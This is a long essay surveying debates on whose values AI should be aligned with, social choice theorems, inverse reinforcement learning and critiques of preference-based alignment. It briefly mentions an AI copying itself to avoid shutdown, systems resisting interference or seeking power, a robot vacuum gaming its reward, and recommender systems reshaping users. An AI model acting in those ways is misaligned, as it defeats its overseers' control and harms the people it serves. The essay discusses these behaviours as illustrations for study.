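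Gabriel cites decolonial critics, who study how colonial relations persist in science and technology, when he warns that building AI around a single moral doctrine could become a form of domination. Kush Varshney, a researcher at IBM, argued in 2023 that companies which fix a model's morality centrally repeat the colonial practice of replacing other people's values with their own. He proposed opening models to communities and to excluded traditions, and drew on the Hindu idea that some duties depend on a person's circumstances. Others point to Ubuntu, a family of ideas in sub-Saharan African philosophy which holds that a person is a person through other persons. An AI system based on Ubuntu would take into account relationships as well as individuals' separate wishes.

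Some governments want more control for similar reasons. Wa Nkongolo (2026), in *Pluralism in AI Governance*, presents South Africa's approach, which emphasizes digital sovereignty and regional solidarity, as an alternative to European and American models of regulation. National control would spread authority more widely than control by a few companies. But it would repeat the problem inside each country, because a government that speaks for "our values" can hide its choice of whose values count, just as a company can when it speaks for human values. Gabriel denies that merely governing a territory gives anyone the right to decide how people there use AI.

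### Three groups and three answers

Giving everyone a say would at least partly answer the authority objection, but it would not answer the existence objection. Vinding (2018) gave an early statement of the existence objection in *Is AI Alignment Possible?*. Vinding thinks that many human values, which people often call fuzzy, are flatly opposed. For example, some philosophers think the future should contain no sentient beings, and others think it should contain as many as possible. Any single goal for a machine would therefore conflict strongly with many people's values. Vinding adds that even one person's preferences are incomplete, because a brain cannot hold enough information to rank every situation the future may bring; our ancestors of ten million years ago, for example, had no view on colonising space.

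LaCroix makes the related point that if "human values" means the values everyone holds, each additional person can only shrink the set, which soon contains nothing specific. Abstractions such as justice and welfare may remain, but they are too general to determine what a machine should do.

The Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician, found a difficulty with settling disagreements by vote. Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to fast for five days. The chatbot could refuse, answer with warnings, or answer plainly. Three groups of equal size rank these behaviours as follows.

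| Group | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | Refuse | Warn | Answer plainly |
| Practical | Warn | Answer plainly | Refuse |
| Impatient | Answer plainly | Refuse | Warn |

Each ranking makes sense. The impatient group wants a plain answer and hates being lectured, so it would rather have a quick refusal and look elsewhere than a warning. If the groups vote on the options two at a time, refusing beats warning by two to one, because the cautious and impatient groups prefer it. Warning beats answering plainly with the votes of the cautious and practical groups, and answering plainly beats refusing with the votes of the practical and impatient groups. The majority's preferences are therefore circular, even though each group's ranking is consistent.

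This lets whoever runs the vote decide the result by choosing the order of the comparisons. If they first put refusing against warning and then put the winner against a plain answer, the plain answer wins. If they start with warning against a plain answer, refusing wins. If they start with a plain answer against refusing, warning wins.

A reward model does not resolve these circular preferences either. Each behaviour wins two thirds of the judgements in one pairing and loses two thirds in another, so fitting the RLHF formula to balanced data from these groups gives all three behaviours the same score. The fitted model predicts an even split on every pair, although two thirds of people favour one side each time.

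Circles of this kind may be uncommon. They can't arise if everyone has a favourite point on a single scale from cautious to permissive and likes an answer less the farther it lies from that point. The impatient group breaks this pattern by preferring both ends of the scale to the middle. Real disputes about chatbots often involve several scales, such as danger, tone and respect for the user, so people's preferences may not fit the pattern.

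Researchers on pluralistic alignment try to avoid reducing disagreement to a single answer. In a 2024 paper, Sorensen and colleagues described three ways to do this. A model can present the range of reasonable answers, adapt to the views of a particular user or group, or give each answer in proportion to how common it is in a population. For the fasting question, adapting to the user would nearly remove the conflict, since the answer mainly affects the person who asked. Adapting works less well when one decision applies to everyone. For example, a hospital that uses a model to allocate a scarce drug can't give each patient the allocation that suits their values.

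LaCroix expects alignment to get harder as systems become more general and reach more people, because more parties with incompatible priorities become involved. AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, was easier to align partly because it had one narrow task and few people had conflicting stakes in how it did that task. LaCroix's claim is about the structure of the problem and is not a measured law. It seems right for chatbots that one company offers to the whole world, but it holds less well where users can set different rules for different settings.

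### Arrow's theorem and the use of it

Majority voting is only one way to combine rankings. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no other way is free of trouble. He asked for a rule that takes each person's ranking of the options and returns a ranking for the group, and he set four conditions:

- The rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings and always returns a complete ranking without circles.
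- If everybody prefers A to B, the group prefers A to B.
- The group's order of A and B depends only on how individuals order A and B, and not on where they place some other option.
- No single person's ranking always prevails.

With at least three options and two or more people, no rule meets all four. A points system shows how a reasonable rule can fail. Each behaviour gets two points for a first place, one for a second and none for a third. In the fasting example, all three behaviours get three points. If the practical group then decides that a plain answer is worse than a refusal, refusing beats warning by four points to three, even though nobody has changed their mind about which of those two is better.

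Arrow's conditions leave out how strongly people feel. If we could measure strength of feeling on a common scale, we could add it up, and the theorem would no longer apply. The pairwise comparisons used in RLHF don't provide that scale. A developer could ask raters how much better an answer is, but would then have to decide whether one person's "much better" should count for as much as another's, which is itself a question about values. So the theorem proves that no method using rankings alone can handle every pattern of disagreement and meet all of Arrow's conditions, but it doesn't prove that every collective decision is arbitrary.

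The AI researcher Peter Eckersley mentioned Arrow's theorem in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2019) but set it aside, because it depends on constraints that "may not apply to AI systems". One was that we cannot compare different people's preferences. The other was the need to give people no reason to misreport what they want, which belongs to later theorems about strategic voting. He based his argument on results in population ethics, so people who cite him for bringing Arrow into alignment get the argument slightly wrong. Population ethics studies how to compare outcomes in which different numbers of people exist, and its results cause trouble even if we know exactly how well off everyone is.

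A rough version of one of these results, by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, starts with a million people who all have very good lives, at a welfare level of 100.

1. Raise them all to 101 and add a vast number of people whose lives are barely worth living, at level 1. Everyone who already existed is better off and the new lives have positive value, so the outcome seems no worse.
2. Even things out, so that everyone in this enlarged population is at level 2. If enough of them were at level 1, this too seems no worse, since it ends a great inequality and benefits nearly all of them.
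3. Raise everybody to level 3. This is clearly better.
4. But everyone is still at a very low level, and it seems that some excellent population, which we can take to be the original million, is at least as good as any number of lives like these.

The first three steps imply that the final population is better than the original one, and the fourth implies that it is not, so no complete ranking can be consistent with all four judgements. Eckersley argued that this affects real systems as well as thought experiments, because software that allocates doctors' time or helps a government weigh risks to life must trade some people's welfare against other people's. Learning the ranking from human feedback doesn't help if the result is still a complete ranking, because the people giving the feedback hold the conflicting judgements too.

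Eckersley's remedy was to let a system leave some comparisons open. Current methods treat a rater who can't choose as having given no information, or as thinking the options are about equally good. He wanted them to allow a third possibility, that the rater is torn between aims that can't be traded against each other. He proved that leaving only one comparison in such a circle open is never enough, because the others, if they all hold, imply an answer to it. At least two must stay open. The system still has to act, and he conceded that no way of deciding what to do, such as asking a human or choosing at random, is ideal.

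The theorems make part of the existence objection precise, though a smaller part than people sometimes suppose. They count against a complete and consistent ranking that honours every strong intuition, but not against a system that has a few firm prohibitions and asks when it is unsure. Eckersley thought similar conflicts were also likely among freedom, fairness and knowledge, although he offered no proof for these.

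### Whether people would agree in the end

Another response is to treat disagreement as temporary, mostly the result of mistakes that a good enough process would correct. *Societal and technological progress* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) finds this idea behind much thinking about alignment and calls it the axiom of rational convergence. The axiom holds that rational people with enough time and information, and free from bias and coercion, would eventually agree on a single ethics. The paper's main example is Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal that AI should follow humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what we would want if we knew more, thought faster and had grown up farther together.

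Leibo and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, compare the axiom to Euclid's postulate about parallel lines. Just as mathematicians can replace that postulate and get another consistent geometry, researchers can drop convergence and still have a theory of AI safety. Instead of asking how to align AI with human values, they would ask, "How can we live together?" Courts, traffic laws and habits of compromise let people cooperate without agreeing on what matters most. A machine should likewise behave appropriately for its setting. A mildly offensive joke may be fine from an assistant for comedy writers but is out of place from one that provides technical support.

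They propose four design principles. Systems should have rich information about their setting, communities should be able to shape the norms of the systems they use, systems should keep learning as norms change, and authority should be shared among many overlapping bodies. The company that makes the underlying model would keep some basic safety limits, and others would adapt the model within those limits.

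Their evidence is that many disagreements persist despite education, information and time to think. This makes convergence unlikely in practice, but it doesn't refute the axiom, which is about ideal conditions that nobody has observed. Developers can't wait to find out whether the axiom is true, because they release their models to people who disagree now. Not all alignment research depends on the axiom, however. Gabriel had already argued in 2020 that even if someone discovered the true moral theory, they would have no reliable way to persuade everyone of it.

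Managing disagreement also leaves some of it in place. Leibo and colleagues mention a religious baker who refuses to make a cake for a same-sex wedding. The baker and the couple may belong to communities with different norms, and letting each community customise its systems does not settle what an ordering system they share should do. Each community will also contain dissenters. Leibo and colleagues respond to the charge of relativism by arguing that norms may vary, but the methods for keeping conflict from tearing a society apart can be studied and improved. This is a fair reply, but it treats preventing violent conflict as something close to a universal value.

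Their answer on dangerous AI is less developed. They expect some systems to seek power, as some people do, and would rely on institutions that stop anyone from gaining too much of it. Such institutions have mostly worked among parties that needed one another. If an AI system could ignore or manipulate these institutions, a patchwork of communities would need some other protection. They advise making feedback decentralised and robust, but don't explain how to do it.

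### Aims that need no theory of everyone's values

Some kinds of alignment don't require a common ranking. The cautious, practical and impatient groups can all want the chatbot not to copy itself to another computer to avoid being shut down. A developer can work on preventing that without knowing which group is right about fasting. Intent alignment doesn't require a common ranking either, since only the operator's wishes count.

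The narrower aims have drawbacks. *Truthful AI* (2021), which uses Christiano's definition, gives the example of a system aligned with someone who wants to deceive other people. The people it deceives have no say in whether it counts as aligned. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) objects more broadly that research has tended to focus on the wishes of a single human operator, which may be irrational or unethical. Making a system obey its operator avoids the existence objection by giving the operator authority over what the system should do.

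Disagreement over values is less of a problem for the goal of avoiding an AI takeover, but it returns when people must decide what to give up. Leibo and colleagues point out that "prevent human extinction" sounds neutral until people ask which sacrifices are acceptable in the meantime and which parts of human life most need preserving. Two governments could both want to prevent a takeover and still disagree about whether to give up a profitable technology for ten years to reduce the risk.

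The existence objection is therefore correct about a goal that some researchers held and many did not need. Nobody will find one complete ranking that respects everyone's values, so a project that depends on finding one is ill-posed. The objection does not apply to avoiding takeover or obeying an operator, since neither requires such a ranking. When a system's decisions bind people who disagree, no target satisfies everybody, but many compromises are acceptable. Finding an acceptable compromise therefore fails Hadamard's uniqueness condition rather than his existence condition, and people need some way to choose among the compromises.

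### Choosing by a fair procedure

Gabriel and Keeling (2025), in *A Matter of Principle?*, argue that a fair process should be used to choose what AI is aligned with. They reject both human intentions and the formula that AI should be helpful, honest and harmless. In their view, these targets are incomplete because they give too little guidance when a system deals with several parties, and the usual defence of them doesn't justify the system to the people it affects. People have little reason to accept an answer just because a company's raters liked it, and more reason if it follows from principles chosen by a fair process, even if they would have preferred other principles.

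Gabriel's 2020 paper had described three such processes. One is to look for principles, such as human rights, that people already share for different reasons. A review of 84 sets of AI guidelines encouraged him because it found that they converged on five principles, including transparency and privacy. But the review also found that the guidelines differed on what the principles meant and came mostly from rich countries. The second process is voting and public debate. The third adapts the philosopher John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", behind which people choose principles without knowing what position they will hold in society. Gabriel thought that people behind the veil would probably want AI to be safe and might insist that it benefit the worst off.

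*Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (2023) reports five online studies of a version of the veil, in which a total of 2,508 participants chose a principle for an AI assistant that helps the members of a group. Those who did not know whether they would be well or badly placed in the group more often chose to have it help the worst off first. So the procedure can change what people choose, in a direction that many would call fairer. The studies don't show that people would reach the same agreement on abortion or blasphemy, where it is much harder to imagine away one's own convictions.

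Critics reply that a fair procedure only replaces the question of whose values count with the question of which procedure to use. Somebody has to decide who takes part, how they vote and what goes on the agenda, and the fasting example showed how much the agenda can matter. Gabriel admitted that voting on principles might bring back the paradoxes of social choice and raise "the prospect of regress". But replacing the question can help if the new one is easier to settle. People who will never agree about God often agree that each adult should have one vote, and they accept defeats under that rule. The regress ends in practice when enough people accept some procedure, although no argument guarantees that they will.

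*Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) argues that general principles do not determine what to do in particular cases, so a set of them leaves many of a model's decisions open even after people have voted for it. All three groups in the fasting example could sign a constitution that says "avoid harm" and "respect people's choices", yet still want different answers. Whoever interprets the principles, by writing examples or judging outputs, exercises some of the authority that the vote was meant to share.

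Schuster and Kilov (2025) argue in *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment* that public input to training is not enough to make an AI system's controversial outputs legitimate. They find that none of crowdsourcing, RLHF and Constitutional AI gives people who reasonably disagree enough reason to accept such an output. They take public health officials as a better model. Most of these officials are unelected, but they work under indirect democratic oversight and can give reasons for their decisions, which the people affected can then contest. This proposal seems the most practical one for AI systems that help decide on benefits or medical care. It fits private conversations with a chatbot less well, since there is usually no decision to appeal.

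### What developers asked the public

The best-known early attempt to share the choice of values with the public was Collective Constitutional AI, from October 2023. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked 1,002 American adults, selected to be roughly representative, what rules a chatbot should follow. Participants cast 38,252 votes on statements and contributed 1,127 of their own. The organisers turned the statements with broad support into a constitution, trained a model on it, and compared that model with one trained on a constitution Anthropic had written.

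The two constitutions overlapped by about half. The public version put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities. In tests, the two models did about equally well at language and mathematics and seemed equally helpful and harmless. The model trained on the public version showed less bias on a standard test of social stereotypes. So public input did not make the model worse, which had been a reasonable worry.

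The experiment had enough participants, since a random sample of 1,000 people gives results within about three percentage points in either direction. But all of them were American, and Anthropic framed the question and helped to edit the statements into principles. The method also selected for agreement by dropping statements that divided the participants, including ones about whether the common good should come before individual rights. The experiment showed that Americans agree on a good deal about chatbots, but it didn't settle what a model should do where they disagree.

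In 2025, OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people from various countries to judge possible answers to contentious requests. It compared their judgements with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. It reported that the participants largely agreed with the document, and it changed some passages where they did not. The exercise tested rules that OpenAI had already written, and OpenAI decided which disagreements to act on.

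In work published in 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind tested whether a model could help people find common ground. Their "Habermas Machine", named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, collects the opinions of a small group, drafts a statement that the group might endorse, and revises it after criticism. More than 5,000 people in Britain took part in the studies. When participants compared its statements with those of human mediators, they preferred the machine's 56% of the time. The system can draft compromises, but people still have to decide who should be in the group and whether anyone must act on the statement.

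The authority objection was right that researchers had relied on the phrase "human values" without saying whose values they meant. The larger developers now publish long documents setting out the behaviour they want, so outsiders can at least see what a company has chosen and argue with it. Publication does not settle whether a company is entitled to make that choice for hundreds of millions of people. The public exercises have not settled it either, because in both the Anthropic and the OpenAI experiments the participants gave advice and the company made the decision.

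## Whether values can be read off preferences

A developer who has decided that an AI system should follow one particular person's values still has to find out what that person values. The usual approach, which Smart and colleagues call the dominant technical paradigm in AI alignment, is to infer the person's preferences from their choices and treat those preferences as their values. Critics object that choices do not determine the preferences behind them, which makes the inference literally ill-posed in Hadamard's sense. They also object that preferences leave out much of what people value, so even a perfect record of them would be the wrong target.

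### Working backwards from behaviour

Reinforcement learning looks for behaviour that maximises a given reward function, while inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function that explains given behaviour. Ng and Russell formally stated the inverse problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). The approach is attractive because some aims are easier to demonstrate than to describe. For example, anyone can film good drivers, even though nobody can write down everything a good driver pays attention to.

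In the simplest version, the observer knows which situations a person can be in, which actions are possible in each, where each action leads, and what the person does every time. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much less a reward counts for each step the person has to wait for it, so the total to maximise is

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The task is to find rewards for which the observed behaviour is the best possible.

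Suppose a woman always walks to the station by the shortest route, wherever in town she starts. A reward of 10 at the station and 0 everywhere else explains this, and so does a reward of 5 at the station. So does a reward of 0 everywhere, because then every route is equally good. Amin and Singh (2016) note in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that no single experiment can rule out a constant reward. The observer can exclude the zero reward by requiring her route to be strictly better than the alternatives, but a reward of one millionth at the station still meets that requirement.

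Ng and Russell therefore added a rule for choosing among the rewards that fit, which Skanda Vaidyanath explains in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a walk-through of their paper. The rule favours rewards under which each observed action beats the next-best action by a wide margin, and it subtracts a penalty of λ times the total size of the rewards. Above a certain λ the best answer is again zero everywhere, so a good value lies just below that point. Tikhonov's remedy was of the same kind. A computer can solve the amended problem efficiently, but the researchers chose to prefer wide margins and small rewards, and nothing in the woman's walk supports that choice.

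The problem of telling means from ends is harder to dismiss. A student who studies every evening may enjoy studying, or may only want to pass the exam. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out how much ambiguity remains when the observer knows exactly how often a person takes each action in each situation. With 10 situations and 3 actions in each, the reward function has 30 unknown numbers. The frequencies give only 2 independent numbers per situation, because the three must add up to 100%, so 10 of the 30 remain undetermined however long the observer watches. Those 10 correspond to how good each situation is as a starting point for later rewards. The behaviour therefore doesn't show how much of an action's appeal comes from the action itself and how much from what it leads to.

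Cao and colleagues also found that an observer can work out a person's rewards, except for a harmless constant, by watching the same person in a sufficiently different environment or with a different discount factor. For instance, the university could cancel the exam, and the observer could see whether the student still opens the books. But the method works only if the observer already knows how the person's choices depend on the rewards, including how noisy the choices are.

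Small mistakes about that dependence can cause large errors in the inferred reward function. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) measured the distance between reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is the distance between opposites. They proved that if the observer gets the discount factor γ even slightly wrong, there is no guarantee that the error will be below 0.5. Roughly speaking, large rewards and penalties that cancel exactly for a person whose γ is 0.99 no longer cancel for an observer who assumes 0.98, and the remainder can outweigh everything else. So the problem can fail Hadamard's stability condition as well as his uniqueness condition.

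These are worst cases. Skalse and Abate also find that, under the common models of noisy choice, the ambiguity is low as long as the system stays in the environment where it learned. A developer who only wants a robot to repeat a demonstrated task may not need to worry. The ambiguity becomes a problem when a machine has to act on someone's values in circumstances that person has never faced.

### Three explanations of one choice

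Most methods allow for human error by assuming that people choose better options more often, but not always. In the Boltzmann model, which borrows a formula from physics, the probability of a choice is proportional to exp(β × utility). The number β measures how rational the chooser is. For two options this becomes

P(a person picks A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(U(A) − U(B))))

RLHF uses this formula to train a reward model, but fixes β at 1. If β is 0, people choose at random. If it is very large, they nearly always take the better option. If it is negative, they tend to take the worse one.

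Suppose that someone picks A over B 73% of the time. The observer can explain this in at least three ways.

| β | How much better A is | β × difference | Predicted share for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 73% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 73% |
| −1 | −1 | 1 | 73% |

The person may be fairly reliable and mildly prefer A, or be less reliable and prefer it more strongly, or habitually pick what they like less. Observing more choices between A and B would not distinguish these cases, because the data determine only the product in the third column.

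If a person had the same positive β in every choice, its size would hardly matter, since halving β and doubling every utility leaves every prediction unchanged. But reliability varies. If a careful rater with β = 1 and a hurried one with β = 0.5 both pick A 73% of the time, a developer who assumes β = 1 for both will conclude that they prefer A equally strongly, when the hurried rater's preference is twice as strong. A negative β is realistic too, since in some parts of life people reliably choose what they would rather not, as when smokers who want to stop keep smoking.

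The Boltzmann model is also an odd account of human error. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) proves guarantees for inferring rewards from someone who fits the model, but points out that such a person would have to estimate the value of every action perfectly. Otherwise, their mistakes would not occur in the exact proportions the model requires.

### Why simplicity does not settle it

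Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, illustrate the problem with a hand of poker. Alice holds excellent cards, but Bob has been betting as though his are better, and she calls. She might want to win his money and think the odds favour her, or she might want to flatter him by letting him win and think his confidence means he has the better hand. The two aims are exact opposites in this hand, yet either one explains the call.

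Watching Alice play more hands would not by itself settle the question. Armstrong and Mindermann assume an observer who already knows what a person would do in every situation. The observer must divide this behaviour into a reward function and a "planner", meaning the whole process, biases included, that turns the reward into action. Without further assumptions, any reward function fits, because it can always be paired with a planner that ignores the reward and produces the same behaviour.

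Scientists usually deal with an excess of explanations by preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measured the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it, and considered three absurd explanations:

- The person wants nothing, and would behave the same way whatever the reward.
- The person is perfectly rational, and every action is exactly what they want at that moment.
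- The person is perfectly perverse, and every action is exactly what they want to avoid.

All three are close to the simplest possible explanation. Any explanation that fits must be able to generate the behaviour, so its program cannot be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour itself. Each absurd explanation consists of that program and a few extra lines. A sensible explanation can be reversed in a similar way. If we flip the sign of every reward and make the planner pursue the opposite of whatever reward it receives, the two changes cancel and the behaviour stays the same. The program is only slightly longer, but under the new explanation the person wants the opposite of everything they wanted under the old one. This is the same reversal as in the third row of the 73% table, applied to a person's whole life.

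A slightly longer explanation can still be much less probable. Under a standard simplicity rule, each extra binary digit halves an explanation's starting probability, so ten extra digits divide it by about a thousand. That could be enough to reject the upside-down explanation. But which explanation is shorter depends partly on the programming language used to write them, and nothing guarantees that the true one is the shortest.

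Armstrong and Mindermann also conjectured that the true explanation is more complex than the absurd ones, because human irrationality is full of detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and a full explanation would have to account for why the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. If the conjecture is false, simplicity does not count against the true explanation, but it is still not enough to identify that explanation. An observer also needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, about which aims are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and cannot learn these from observation alone.

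### The case against preferentism

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that even if the observer could find the right utility function, it would still be a poor guide. They oppose a cluster of four theses that they call preferentism. Most approaches to alignment assume at least two of them.

| Subject | Preferentist thesis | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
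| How people choose | They roughly maximise a utility function | They err systematically, and some of their values have no common scale |
| What rationality is | Rational agents, including advanced AI, maximise expected utility | This is neither necessary nor sufficient for rationality |
| Serving one person | An aligned system satisfies that person's preferences | Preferences shift between times and settings, and may be unacceptable |
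| Serving many people | An aligned system satisfies their combined preferences | The total need not match anyone's welfare, or what is right |

Their example of values without a common scale is a choice between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and emigrating to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. Someone may be unable to say which is better without thinking them equally good. If they did think them equally good, adding a hundred pounds to one option would decide the choice, and for many people it would not. A utility function can't express this, because it gives each option a number, and two numbers are either equal or one is larger. In inverse reinforcement learning, the problem is that too many functions fit. For a person with such values, no function fits exactly, so Hadamard's existence condition fails too.

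Preferences also carry little information about reasons. Suppose someone takes the train instead of flying. An assistant should mention a cheap flight next time if the reason was cost, but not if it was fear of flying. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues hold that people construct preferences out of values such as honesty, beauty or health, so a system that learns only the preferences will generalise badly to new choices. They would instead model a person as judging the options by several values, trading these off where possible, and then deciding, perhaps with some options still unranked. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds that people form some of their preferences while interacting with an AI system, which makes these preferences even less independent of the system that is meant to be aligned with them.

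A preferentist can reply that people ought to have complete preferences even if they don't, because otherwise a trader could exploit them. Suppose Ann has a holiday in Rome that includes a free dinner. She prefers it to the same holiday without the dinner, but can't rank either against a holiday in Oslo. She therefore has no objection to trading Rome with dinner for Oslo, or to then trading Oslo for Rome without dinner, but after both trades she has lost the dinner. Researchers have used arguments of this kind to conclude that any sufficiently advanced AI will maximise expected utility, which is the sum of the utilities of all possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability.

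Zhi-Xuan and colleagues answer that an agent can follow a rule from recent work in decision theory and never accept an option worse than one it has already turned down. Ann gave up Rome with dinner, so she refuses Rome without dinner and keeps Oslo. She avoids the loss without ranking the two cities, so at least this argument does not show that rational agents must have a utility function.

Maximising expected utility is not enough either, because the theory describes how to pursue aims consistently, not whether the aims are good, so a consistent sadist satisfies it. It also rules out very little behaviour, since even a machine that does nothing maximises a utility function that rewards doing nothing. If so, researchers can build systems that leave some options unranked, and alignment need not mean finding the one correct utility function.

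The usual theoretical case for combining many people's preferences comes from the economist John Harsanyi. He proved in 1955 that if every person and the group all maximise expected utility, and the group prefers whatever everybody prefers, then the group's utility must be a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities. The proof is sound, but it assumes that preferences are complete, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject, and it doesn't determine the weights. In practice, developers also often add up answers to the wrong question. For example, users may say they would enjoy a chatbot that can reproduce copyrighted stories, but that doesn't settle whether the chatbot should do it.

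### Standards for a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want AI systems to follow standards that suit their social role, rather than follow preferences. Everyone affected should have a say in those standards. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road. A general assistant should behave as a good assistant would. It should admit uncertainty about what its user wants, and help with a hard choice without pretending to know which option is better. It should also leave room for the user's values to grow, and refuse to harm other people.

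They argue that developers already do much of this under another name. When a rater in an RLHF project judges which answer is more helpful or truthful, they are applying a standard rather than reporting which answer would make their own life better. Their preferences are evidence of what that standard requires. This is a convincing account of how RLHF works in practice, and it also explains why the results may not carry over to other tasks. A judgement that one answer follows instructions better is little evidence of how someone should live.

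However, a machine can meet the standards of its role without being well aligned. Propagandists and loan sharks, for example, have roles with clear standards of success. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues can reply that the people affected would never agree to those standards, but then the agreement is what protects people, and the difficulties about who takes part in it return. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues expect agreement on standards to be far easier than agreement on a ranking of all outcomes, which seems likely, though they don't test it. Even within its role, a good assistant also still has to infer what its user wants.

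### Adding what the data leave out

Engineers routinely solve ill-posed inverse problems. A CT scanner computes an image of the inside of a body from X-rays taken at many angles, and because small measurement errors could spoil the result, its software favours plausible images. The body has a definite structure even though the problem of recovering it is ill-posed. Inferred values are harder to check than scans, because engineers can test a scanner on an object whose inside they already know, but AI developers have no person whose true values they already know. Checking that the inferred values predict behaviour is not enough, since Armstrong and Mindermann's absurd explanations also predict it perfectly.

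A system can act without resolving all of the ambiguity. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) proposes choosing whatever has the smallest worst-case loss across all the rewards that fit the data. In the 73% example, if β must be positive, A is better under every remaining explanation, so the system can safely choose it. But if β may just as well be negative, each explanation has a mirror image in which the preference is reversed, and A is as risky as B. The method therefore works only after someone has ruled out the perverse explanations.

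People rule out perverse explanations of behaviour without noticing. When a man walks into a glass door, nobody supposes that he wanted to hurt himself. Armstrong and Mindermann take such everyday agreement as evidence that people share normative assumptions, since their theorem applies to human observers too. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that a machine could assume what psychologists call resource rationality, meaning that people do about as well as their limited time, memory and attention allow. A system with this assumption would treat slips as mistakes rather than preferences, and would give more weight to decisions that people had thought about for longer. The assumption may exclude the perverse explanations, though Zhi-Xuan and colleagues do not prove that it does. People's assumptions also vary, and Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study in which Americans and Indians explained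 the same behaviour in systematically different ways.

Language models offer a more practical answer, because they learn from text as well as from choices. People write about what they regret, what tempted them and what they did by accident, and they use words like "kind" and "unfair" in millions of contexts. In 2024, when models were much weaker than today's, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues thought that models might learn a fair approximation of such concepts in this way, but doubted that they could reason reliably with them.

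Strictly speaking, the theorem applies to text too, because writing is behaviour and a perfectly perverse person would also lie about what they want. Text is evidence of people's values only if we assume they mostly mean what they write. That assumption is reasonable, and it brings in a great deal of information that bare choices lack. But a model can know what people value without acting on it, as Grietzer's objection to the Berkeley Model implies.

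### Who answers for the assumptions

Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, replies that added assumptions only move the problem. He calls the attempt to specify values "ill-posed as a complete solution to alignment", partly because facts about what people do cannot establish what anyone ought to do. He argues that researchers who treat human values as a utility function are already making a commitment about values, though they present it as a modelling choice.

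This treats two questions as one. What a person values is a fact about that person, even if it is hard to discover, but whether a machine should act on those values is a moral question. A developer who has already decided to serve someone has answered the moral question, rightly or wrongly, and only needs to find out what that person values. In practice, though, the two questions are hard to separate, because deciding which of a person's choices are mistakes partly means deciding what is good for them. For example, a woman who buys lottery tickets every week may have misjudged the odds, or she may enjoy imagining a win. An assistant will try to dissuade her if it assumes the first, but will remind her of the draw if it assumes the second.

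In RLHF, the developer makes a decision of this kind when it fixes β at 1, which treats all raters as equally reliable. Outsiders can rarely inspect such an assumption in the training code, so it is harder for them to dispute than a published constitution.

The objection exposed a gap in any project that relied on behaviour alone to reveal values, but it does not count against projects whose assumptions are stated and open to challenge. Skalse and Abate recommend checking inferred rewards carefully and combining behaviour with other sources of data. For the lottery player, it may be most useful to ask why she buys the tickets, although the assistant must then decide how far to trust her answer.

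## The assumption of a fixed objective

In most AI textbooks, people give a machine an objective and the machine finds the best way to achieve it. Stuart Russell calls this the standard model of AI, and he co-wrote the textbook from which many AI researchers learned it. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he argued that the model is a mistake because people can hardly ever state what they want completely and correctly. He proposed building machines that treat the objective as uncertain. Later researchers, including Russell, have pointed out that this proposal still assumes a person has an objective that doesn't change.

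### Russell's standard model

*If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) describes the standard model as "we define the objectives and the machine does the rest". A route planner, for example, receives a destination and a cost for each road, and finds the route with the lowest total cost. In reinforcement learning, the objective is a reward function. Other disciplines follow the same model: control engineers minimise a cost function, statisticians minimise an expected error, and economists maximise welfare or profit.

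Giving a machine a fixed objective works well for chess, where the objective is easy to state. For other tasks, people leave things they care about out of the objective. Russell's textbook gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that earns a reward each time it cleans up dirt, and does best by dumping the dirt and cleaning it up again. A more capable machine makes the problem worse, because it will find more ways to meet the stated objective while sacrificing what people left out. It may also gather resources and resist interference, since both help with almost any objective.

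Russell's *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* gives social media as a present-day example. A system that selects posts to maximise clicks can learn what people like, but Russell argues it will also learn to change people so that their clicks become easier to predict. His source is a magazine article he co-wrote, so the claim is better read as a hypothesis than a finding.

Russell thinks the error came from applying to machines a definition of intelligence that makes sense only for people, who are entitled to pursue their own objectives. He thinks machines should pursue ours. He also finds it strange that AI researchers accepted in the 1980s that a machine must be uncertain about the state of the world, yet kept treating its objective as known. They did so even for problems such as recommending medical treatment, where patients, relatives, doctors and insurers may want different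 things.

There was a technical justification for assuming a fixed objective. If an action has an 80% chance of being worth +10 and a 20% chance of being worth −20, a machine can treat it as worth the average, which is 4, and behave exactly as it would if it took the uncertainty into account. But this holds only if the machine can learn nothing more about the objective, so the average is not enough when the machine can learn from people.

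Russell's alternative has three principles. The machine's only objective is to realise human preferences, it is at first uncertain what they are, and its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour. The second principle was new. The objections to preferentism apply to the first, and the difficulty of inferring rewards from behaviour applies to the third.

### A game with one shared objective

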